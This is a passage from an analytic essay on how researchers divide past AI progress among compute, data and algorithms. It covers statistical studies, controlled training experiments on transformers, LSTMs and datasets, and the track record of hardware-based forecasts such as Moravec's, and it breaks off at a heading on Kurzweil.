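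Epoch found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was only about as good as GPT-5.5 at security tasks. The version that Anthropic released in April was much stronger, so a large part of the gain in hacking ability came late in training. That gain could have come from more reinforcement learning in security environments or from continuing the original training for longer. Outsiders could have looked for clues in Anthropic's chip purchases if the missing input was compute for a larger model, but they had almost nothing to watch if it was a method or a private set of environments.

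## Statistical studies: dividing past progress among compute, data and algorithms

Case histories can show which input came last, but they cover only a few famous systems. Statistical studies cover hundreds of models and estimate how much each input contributed. Companies reveal little about their methods, but researchers can often find a model's test scores and release date and estimate its training compute.

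### Subtracting compute from progress

Cunningham and colleagues compare the usual method to the Solow residual, which is the economic growth left over after economists subtract the effects of extra labour and capital. For AI, a simplified version fits this equation to data on many models:

ln L = c − β ln C − γt

L is the avoidable part of a model's loss, C is its training compute, t is its release date in years and c is a constant. The fitted β measures how much compute reduces the loss, and γ measures how much the loss falls each year when compute stays the same. Solving for C with L fixed shows that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of e^(γ/β) a year, which is the result researchers report.

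Suppose that in one year training compute grows fourfold and ln L falls by 0.12. If β is 0.05, the extra compute accounts for 0.05 × ln 4, or 0.069, of the fall. The other 0.051 is γ. Since e^(0.051/0.05) is about 2.8, researchers would usually say that algorithms had become about 2.8 times as efficient.

However, these studies have not measured any algorithms, and the remainder includes everything besides compute that improved over time. Suppose that after a year, better algorithms make each operation worth A times as much and better text makes it worth Q times as much. Then γ equals β(ln A + ln Q), and the reported gain is A × Q. The equation fits equally well whether a 2.8-fold gain comes entirely from algorithms or from a 1.4-fold gain in algorithms and a 2-fold gain in data.

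Training on more data, rather than better data, counts as using more compute, because twice as many tokens take twice as many operations. An equation of this kind therefore has no separate term for data.

### Results for images and text

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, extended a dataset of 124 image-recognition models. They fitted each model's ImageNet accuracy to its compute, number of training images and year. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

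In their equation, the benefit of each factor depends on the others, so they divided the credit using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Suppose an old system scores 40%, a new algorithm alone raises this to 60%, more compute alone raises it to 50%, and the two together raise it to 80%. The algorithm adds 20 points if it is added before the compute and 30 if it is added after. Its Shapley value is the average, 25 points, or 62.5% of the 40-point improvement. Compute gets the other 15 points.

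| Comparison | Algorithms | Compute | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The algorithms' share of progress ranges from 25% to 71% depending on which two networks are compared. Estimates also depend on the performance target. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown had earlier found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that an easier or harder target could change that pace by about a factor of ten, because old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but may never reach a hard one.

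*Algorithmic progress in language models* used a similar approach on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, measuring how well they predicted Wikipedia and newspaper text. The compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023 this compounds to a gain of about 22,000 times, while training compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute therefore accounted for about 58% of the growth in effective compute. The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, because no comparison within the dataset showed a gain as large as 10,000 times.

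Shapley values for particular pairs of models gave compute a larger share, between 60% and 95%. Better methods accounted for 33% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2018 transformer, but only 7% of the improvement from that transformer to GPT-3. The compute share includes both larger models and more text. According to the study, the remaining share mixes better algorithms with better data, and the effects of new methods and larger training runs are hard to separate because the two tended to arrive together.

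### Computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) used a simpler method in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They fitted a line relating performance in five fields to the logarithm of computing power, then calculated how much of the variation in performance it accounted for.

| Field | Variation accounted for | Gain with ten times the computing power | Data points |
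|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 242 Elo points | 31 |
| Go | 49% | 246 Elo points | 104 |
| Temperature forecasts, 3–7 days ahead | 73–94% | About a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 87% | 6.7 GDT points | 5 |
| BP's exploratory offshore drilling | 85% | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 |

Thompson and colleagues removed the time trend from the oil figures, since drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. Their other fits include no date, so methods that improved alongside computers count as computing power, which is the reverse of the problem with the remainder. They say that their figures implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the hardware.

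Chess algorithms improved greatly. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, several years before Deep Blue did so with far more computing power. In Go, a better algorithm also led people to use more hardware. Monte Carlo tree search made it seem possible to beat a professional, so the developers of MoGo turned to supercomputers in 2008. If researchers fit performance to computing power alone, they attribute all of the improvement to hardware, including the part that came from better algorithms.

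Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power causes the improvements, because engineers test this directly. American weather forecasters, for instance, can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would give better forecasts. Such tests are good evidence that computing power helps, but they don't show that it supplied 73–94% of past progress.

The protein-folding result is the weakest. Its five data points include both versions of AlphaFold, which differed in architecture as well as computing power. The estimate that computing power accounted for 87% of the progress therefore doesn't rule out that the new architecture arrived last.

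### When developers differ in skill

The 2024 language-model study assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that some developers have better methods, which may affect how much compute or data they use. The study's equation underestimates algorithmic progress if the most skilful developers also train on the most data, because it attributes some of their skill to scale, and overestimates it if they use their skill to train on less data.

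In the example above, a true β of 0.07 would mean compute accounted for 0.097 of the 0.12 improvement. The gain from better methods would then be only a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 2.8.

Whitfill compares the exponents for dataset size, which are about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the language-model study. Taken at face value, the difference means the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, so the halving time would be over six years instead of 8.4 months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, since the experiments and the study could differ for many other reasons. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when skill and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

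Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reduce this problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then used the equation

capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b represents the quality of the methods and data. In the Llama families, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

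The result still depends heavily on k. Using only Llama 2 models gives a factor of 4, while using only Llama 3.1 models gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates a separate effect for each major developer. It uses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of this period, or about 3.5-fold a year.

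Developers differed far more than this. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even after adjusting for developer and date, the model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th. A model's release date is therefore a poor measure of how good its methods were.

The share due to compute also depends on the models considered. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation among all 809 models but 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model in the last period. The top models' compute had grown almost 5,000-fold, far more than any gain in efficiency. Mertens and colleagues count good datasets as part of a company's "secret sauce", so their study doesn't separate data from algorithms either.

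### The current range of estimates

Progress looks faster when researchers track the model that reaches an existing level of capability with the least compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a trend to such models at each level and averages the results. This measures how quickly others can catch up with an old capability, and it may be a poor guide to what drives progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues similarly find that the compute major developers needed to reach a low score fell 50-fold, but that compute accounted for most of the progress at the frontier.

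In 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone study, gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Unlike most of the statistical estimates, his guess includes gains from reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage.

| Source | Annual fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, images | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
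| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress only | 3.5× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Anson Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, catching up | 60× | – |

The rows measure different things, so their average would mean little. The older figures are still widely used. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's estimate of 2 to 6 times a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes both the 2022 and 2024 estimates in its pooled figure.

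### How much of the remainder is data

A rate of ten times a year implies a million-fold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho doubts that algorithms alone could explain this, because the two models' designs are not so different. Scale-dependence may explain part of the gain. He calculates that the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, though he has to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

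Beren Millidge thinks a large part of the remainder is better data. Developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully processed and often computer-generated text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Qwen3 was also trained on more data, so data quality may not explain the whole difference. Developers' heavy spending on data suggests they find it valuable too.

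Models can also learn from the output of a larger model, a technique called distillation. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the larger BERT's performance with about 3% of its training compute. In a statistical study, this would look like a roughly thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but that figure excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Ho also notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so distillation can't be the whole explanation.

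Millidge argues mainly from experience and examples. Measuring the share of progress due to data requires experiments that change one input at a time, such as those of Patel and Han. Even then, some improvements count as both data and algorithms, such as a program that picks out useful web pages.

If Millidge is right, statistical studies have overstated the role of new algorithms, which favours the missing-input explanation of progress. But when developers improve data in private, outsiders get little warning of a jump.

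### How much compute new methods needed

A new method may have to wait for hardware if developing it requires large experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

About half of the innovations used less compute than GPT-2's training run, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100 GPUs. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine. This is evidence that many new methods can be tested without waiting for the largest computers.

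Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and need only a short test. But a short test can still require many chips. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among GPUs, used hardware with almost 600 times the capacity of the transformer team's machine. ZeRO was also of little use until models became too large for one GPU, much as the Chinchilla correction had to wait for large training runs.

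For the other innovations, the compute used in experiments grew about 2.5 times a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3 times a year, so researchers were also spending more. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, at about five times a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If both trends continue, the compute used in a typical experiment will halve each year relative to that of the largest training runs.

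Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier research and later tests at larger scale, so finding these methods took more compute than he counts. But researchers with plenty of chips may run larger experiments than they need. The sample also excludes secret methods and reinforcement learning. The study therefore shows that many successful tests used modest amounts of compute, but not how much hardware the whole search for a method requires.

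### Why an average share does not identify a trigger

These studies mostly divide up a trend, whereas a jump is a departure from one. Suppose a benchmark score rises by ten points a year for nine years, with compute adding nine points each year and better algorithms adding one. In the tenth year compute again adds nine points, but a new algorithm adds 11. Compute supplies 90 of the decade's 110 points, or 82%, but the new algorithm accounts for all ten points by which the tenth year's gain exceeds the usual gain.

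An average rate of improvement can be misleading for conventional algorithms. Thompson and Sherry covered 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves a particular problem exactly, such as sorting a list. After its first algorithm, the average family had 1.44 improvements large enough to count. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15% a year. At that size, 30% of families improved faster than hardware, compared with 43% for problems with a billion items. But hardware improved smoothly, while algorithms had "large, but infrequent improvements". A single thousandfold improvement in 40 years averages out to 19% a year, whichever year it happens.

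Neural networks may be similar. Gundlach and colleagues think progress in these networks consists of long periods of small refinements with an occasional change of architecture. The equation at the start of this section can't represent this pattern, because it assumes that the remainder grows at a constant rate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* tested whether the rate changed at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. It found a pronounced difference only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and had too little data to rule out smaller changes. According to the study, its method gives no reliable information about short periods or particular innovations.

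The date of a jump depends on the order in which events actually occurred, which Shapley values don't take into account. Suppose a system needs a method, hardware and a dataset, and works only when it has all three. Whichever input comes last accounts for the whole gain, and each comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit. This holds whether the dataset arrived 20 years before the others or the day before the breakthrough.

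Ho and colleagues also built a method to directly detect changes in the pace of progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none, and it can't identify which input caused a real acceleration.

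## Controlled training experiments

The effects of better methods and larger training runs are hard to separate in statistical studies. Experimenters can separate them by training models that differ in only one respect, such as the architecture or the training text. But every comparison needs new training runs, and researchers outside the large companies can afford only small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the gains from new methods depend on compute, and Patel and Han tested how those gains depend on data.

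### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing a single component each time with an alternative, usually an older one. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which was high enough that every version could reach it.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
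| The AdamW optimiser instead of the simpler SGD | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | 1.17× |
| A simpler kind of normalisation, RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Different learning-rate schedules | Under 1.05× |

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, and the optimiser is the rule for adjusting the parameters. None of these changes doubled efficiency. Papers that introduced a method usually reported larger gains from it than later papers that compared it with others.

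Researchers often multiply such gains together. Multiplying the gains from improvements in normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule gives a predicted combined gain of 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all these improvements at once, which produced something close to the original transformer, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the reverted one. With the switch from the LSTM to the transformer included, the predicted gain is 21.7 and the measured gain is 7.9.

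They compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in a real Model T because it doesn't suit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The same problem could affect the earlier estimate of AlexNet's score without its new elements, since that estimate added up effects that Krizhevsky and colleagues had measured separately.

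The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though. The measured gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to models of many sizes. Comparing individual training curves gives 2.7 and 5.9, so the gain from refinements since 2017 may be larger than 1.33.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

To see how the gain changes with compute, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at sizes from about 1.6 million to 20 or 30 million parameters. They trained both on the same web text and tuned each architecture separately. The final experiments took three days on eight V100 GPUs.

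The losses closely fitted the formula L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α), where 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can avoid. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For the modern transformer, A is 86.2 and α is 0.093.

An LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP therefore has an avoidable loss of 39.7 × (10¹⁶)^(−0.067), or 3.36. A transformer reaches the same loss when 86.2 × C^(−0.093) = 3.36, which gives a C of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a seventh of the LSTM's compute. The same calculation for larger LSTMs gives the following results.

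| LSTM's compute (FLOP) | Loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26× |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94× |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340× |

The formulas also imply that the LSTM would be the better choice below about 10¹³ FLOP. A method that performs worse than another at one scale can therefore far outperform it at a different scale.

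The refinements made to the transformer since 2017 shifted the scaling curve slightly and barely changed its slope. The transformer with its older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093.

### Rebalancing model size and data

The Chinchilla correction was the other strongly scale-dependent change. Under OpenAI's 2020 formulas, most additional compute went towards a larger model. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. Under the 2022 Chinchilla formula, the developer would make the model 2.8 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text.

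Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting the 2020 advice on model size and token count, without training new models. They put the recommended sizes and counts into the Chinchilla formula for loss, then worked out the least compute that would reach the same loss with the best balance of the two. By their equation, the best balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴.

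This supports Byrnes's guess that researchers found the correction soon after it began to matter. At the compute budget of the first GPT model, the correction would have saved a developer less than a fifth of the compute. At GPT-3's budget, the same equation implies that a developer who followed the 2020 formulas exactly would have used eleven times the compute needed. OpenAI's actual choice for GPT-3 was less extreme.

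### From a small gain to a large one

At small scale, all the improvements together give a gain of about 76-fold, far below the 22,000-fold gain that the statistical study *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for 2012–2023. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this total by multiplying their measured gain of 7.9 by estimates from other research: about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens.

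Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their budget for 2023, raises the total gain to a factor of about 3,360. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction a factor of 3.7, and the improvements they treat as independent of scale a factor of 2.6. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total leaves out datasets and tokenisation.

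If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from the growing benefit of two of them. But the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude of compute.

Small errors in the slope produce very large errors in the total gain over that distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction and kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. It ranged from 17 to 2.16 million when they fixed the coefficient A instead, but that test is less reasonable because it also changes the predicted losses for models they trained. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930, about twice the current figure.

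Better tuning could also narrow the gap, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. Similarly, SGD long seemed far worse than newer optimisers for training transformers, until researchers found settings that removed much of the difference.

xLSTM, a recent redesign of the LSTM that can process a passage in parallel during training, can reverse the result. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a Llama 2-style transformer across 672 training runs using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, and xLSTM reached a lower loss for the same compute. Long passages favour xLSTM because attention uses more compute per token as passages get longer. Most of these runs used passages of 8,192 tokens, compared with 128 in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

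The exponent of 0.067 therefore describes a plain LSTM of the kind available in 2012, not every recurrent network. This weakens the case that only the transformer could have made large training runs worthwhile. But xLSTM, like the state-space model that Morris cites, came after the transformer, so its existence doesn't show that researchers could have built it in 2017.

### Gains that shrink with scale

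Some improvements help large models less than small ones. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) tested ten carefully tuned optimisers. The best ones trained a model with 100 million parameters 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but a model with 1.2 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast. A laboratory that chose its methods from small tests alone would overestimate these optimisers and might discard a method that, like the transformer, helps large models more.

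The gains from most refinements may depend little on scale. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same data and eight GPUs. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that efficiency on this task has improved about 1.6-fold a year since 2019. The competition's improvements gave similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger ones for the smaller model. But some of the tricks probably help only in this contest, and its rules exclude the large architectural changes that are most likely to depend on scale.

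### Progress compared with what?

When a method's efficiency gain depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used as the reference. Suppose that adding a mixture of experts doubles a transformer's efficiency at every scale. Compared with an LSTM, the new model is about 190 times as efficient at the performance the LSTM reaches with 10²⁰ FLOP, and about 680 times as efficient at the performance the LSTM reaches with 10²² FLOP.

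A developer that only increases its compute from the lower level to the higher one appears to have improved its algorithms 3.6-fold when its model is compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the model is twice as efficient at both levels, so there has been no algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of mixture-of-experts models improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and by 0% a year relative to ordinary transformers.

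Both rates are correct. The comparison with LSTMs measures how far the field has moved from its old methods, but someone forecasting the next new method needs to know whether researchers are still improving on current ones. A trend measured against an old method could stay fast and steady for years after those improvements had stopped.

However, the 0% figure assumes that a mixture of experts always doubles efficiency. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other estimates a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but either result would mean that progress relative to ordinary transformers also came partly from growing compute.

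### Crossing yearly recipes with yearly datasets

Gundlach and colleagues used the same dataset throughout. Patel and Han varied the data as well, taking one public model recipe (the architecture, optimiser and other training settings) and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's, and the newest was that of OLMo 2, an openly documented model.

Patel and Han compared these models using OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing the models' losses would have been unfair, because a model tends to predict text better when that text resembles its training data. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length. For each combination of recipe and data, Patel and Han looked for the best balance between model size and number of tokens.

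They trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest was only about an eighth of the compute used for the first GPT. To measure a gain, they found the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or data collection matched the score of an older one at a given budget. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, this gave the gains of 12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes.

They also tested whether a new recipe needed new data to work well. Suppose the oldest recipe and data together score 30, a new recipe alone adds 3 points, and new data alone adds 8. If the effects are independent, using both scores 41. If the recipe instead worked only with the new data, the score with the old data would stay at 30.

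At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations and fitted an equation that adds a recipe effect to a data effect. It accounted for 88% of the variance in the scores. They trained each combination only once at this stage, so the other 12% includes random noise as well as any real interactions between recipe and data.

Effects that add on a test score do not necessarily multiply as savings in compute. Multiplying the separate savings of 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold, but Patel and Han's figure for the newest recipe and data together is 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. As with the separate improvements to the transformer, multiplication overstates the combined effect. One possible reason is that very small models do little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, which would limit how far better data and recipes can cut compute before every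 combination does badly.

The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES mostly tests knowledge of ordinary English prose, so a test of programming might have ranked the collections differently. Their choice of one recipe and one collection per year also affects the totals.

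They explain the small gain from recipes by saying that much of this work made larger amounts of compute usable. Compute-equivalent gains can miss this kind of improvement. Suppose an old recipe becomes unstable above 10²¹ FLOP and a new one remains stable. No amount of extra compute would let the old recipe match the new one at 10²³ FLOP, so the gain at that scale is undefined. A test at 10¹⁹ FLOP might show no difference between them.

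### Would the gain from data survive at scale?

The twelvefold gain from data may also change with compute. Much of the improvement in public datasets came from stricter filtering. Patel and Han point out that small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas large ones may be able to learn from nearly any text.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, the smallest of which kept about 2% of the text. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, but for models with at least 330 million parameters, it eventually gave the lowest loss. Filters remove some useful text along with the rubbish, and a model that has already been trained on the remaining text many times gains little from repeating it.

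The compute needed for this reversal rises with the size of the dataset. For a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on the whole dataset could beat training on a standard filtered version from about 10³⁰ FLOP, around three million times GPT-3's training compute. This prediction is a long extrapolation from samples of at most ten billion tokens. Filtering may therefore remain worthwhile for years, but the gain from filtering measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP is a poor estimate of the gain in a much larger run.

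Gundlach suspects that improving data quality, with quantity held constant, raised efficiency only about two- to fourfold between GPT-2 and recent attempts to reproduce it. Those attempts needed far fewer tokens than GPT-2 to match its score on a common-sense test. But GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text many times and had a poor balance of model size and data, so part of the saving came from using data more efficiently rather than from better data. Gundlach finds a larger role for data more plausible on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

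### How both results can be true

One experiment found that a method's gain depends strongly on compute, and the other found that it depends little on data. These findings are compatible because the experiments compared different methods. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2's, already used a transformer, so their comparison left out the switch to transformers, the change whose gain depends most on scale.

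As a rough calculation, suppose that better data has the same effect as multiplying compute by 12. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formulas, that would double the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. An experiment that trained both architectures on both old and new data should therefore show a clear interaction between architecture and data.

The same improvement in data would change the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017-style one by only about 11%, because their exponents are almost equal. Patel and Han probably would not have noticed such a small effect in their noisy scores. Their finding of near-independence is good evidence about successive versions of the transformer, but it may not hold for a new architecture.

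The statistical estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the experimental total of 3,360. A gain from data could easily account for the difference, but Fogelson, a co-author of the experimental paper, warned in an online comment against combining the studies in this way. The team does not claim that data must make up the difference, or that their results show what drove improvements in capabilities more broadly.

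One reason for caution is that the 22,000 and 3,360 figures are both based on how well models predict text, whereas Patel and Han measured answers to questions. Better data can greatly improve the answers without reducing the loss as much. The difference between the two figures could also come from better tokenisation, many small improvements that nobody tested or an error in the extrapolation. A 25% change in the exponent gap would push the experimental total above 22,000, leaving nothing for data to explain.

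### When a method begins to matter

Because of scale-dependence, a method can have its greatest effect many years after its invention. Suppose a new architecture needs twice as much compute as the current one in tests at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but its advantage grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's did over the LSTM. It would break even at about 10¹⁹ FLOP and be ten times as efficient at about 5 × 10²². A developer that started with 10¹⁸ FLOP and increased its compute 4.5-fold a year would reach those points after about 1.6 and 7 years.

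A researcher who tested the architecture only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject it. Tests at several scales would make it possible to estimate both dates, although a 25% error in the exponent gap would move the second to anywhere between 5.7 and 9.5 years. In this example, the new algorithm comes first and hardware determines when it becomes useful.

Hardware may also affect when researchers recognise a good method. Gundlach and colleagues note that a scale-dependent improvement can look modest in small tests, so limited compute also makes it harder to discover. Forethought argues that discovery becomes easier as compute grows, because even a badly implemented version of the method will eventually outperform a well-tuned rival. This is a reason to expect new architectures to follow increases in hardware, but the evidence for it is mainly two cases, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

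The advantage grows smoothly, so it needn't cause a capability jump. A jump could occur if developers ignored the architecture until it was ten times as efficient and then switched. At the same rate of compute growth, they would gain about a year and a half of progress in a single step.

In Patel and Han's experiments, ordinary web text and refinements to the transformer each helped without the other. If the two had been needed in fixed proportions, refining the transformer would have added nothing while data was the limiting input. The results suggest that a new text collection would not have made recent refinements much more useful.

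With reinforcement learning, however, Llama gained far less than Qwen until Gandhi and colleagues changed Llama's earlier training data. A new dataset is therefore more likely to cause a jump when a training method barely works without it than when it only speeds up a method that already works.

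## The track record of forecasts timed by hardware and data

Forecasting an AI ability from an input such as hardware or data requires estimating how much of that input the ability needs and when that much will be available. Forecasters have often got one estimate roughly right and the other badly wrong, so it helps to score them separately.

### Moravec's brain-equivalent computer

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, believed that computing power sets the pace of AI. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he estimated how much computing power a human-level machine would need by comparing the retina with computer vision programs. The retina makes about a million edge and motion detections ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000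 times as large as the retina, which implies that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this level in the 2020s. By the early 2020s, gaming graphics cards that cost around $1,000 could do about 100 trillion low-precision operations a second. Treating those operations as equivalent to Moravec's instructions favors his forecast, because they suit only some kinds of calculation. Even so, the hardware forecast was good for one made more than 20 years ahead.

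His earlier forecasts had been much less successful. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how they changed.

| Made in | Operations a second needed | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | 10¹² | About ten years, with a project on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | About 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
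| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | About 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

The first two dates depended on large budgets that never came. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers' computers stayed at about a million instructions a second because, as computing got cheaper, researchers moved from $10 million machines to $10,000 ones.

Spending later moved the other way, and Moravec's 1998 forecast didn't allow for that either. A machine that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about a century to train GPT-3. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites the *New York Times* for a total of almost 10²⁷ operations to train GPT-6 Astra, which would take the same machine about 300,000 years. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a mind, which is far less than the computation needed to train one.

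The $1,000 limit was also too strict. Grace (2015) calculates that a $1,000 human-level machine working 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about $0.16 an hour and could earn at least several hundred times that. Companies would therefore buy human-level machines long before the price fell to $1,000.

Moravec's evidence came from fields such as chess and speech recognition, where progress had followed computer speed. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, raised the more basic objection that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power. These researchers worked on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, where faster chips might not help. Moravec agreed that intelligence needs "terabytes of accumulated knowledge", but still thought computing power was the main constraint.

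Both had a point. Machines did begin to converse like people in the 2020s, but they were neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. Moravec had expected commercial robots to drive progress, and thought more specialised designs were much better than neural networks for controlling them. His date looks accurate mainly because of developments he didn't predict.

### Kurzweil's dates

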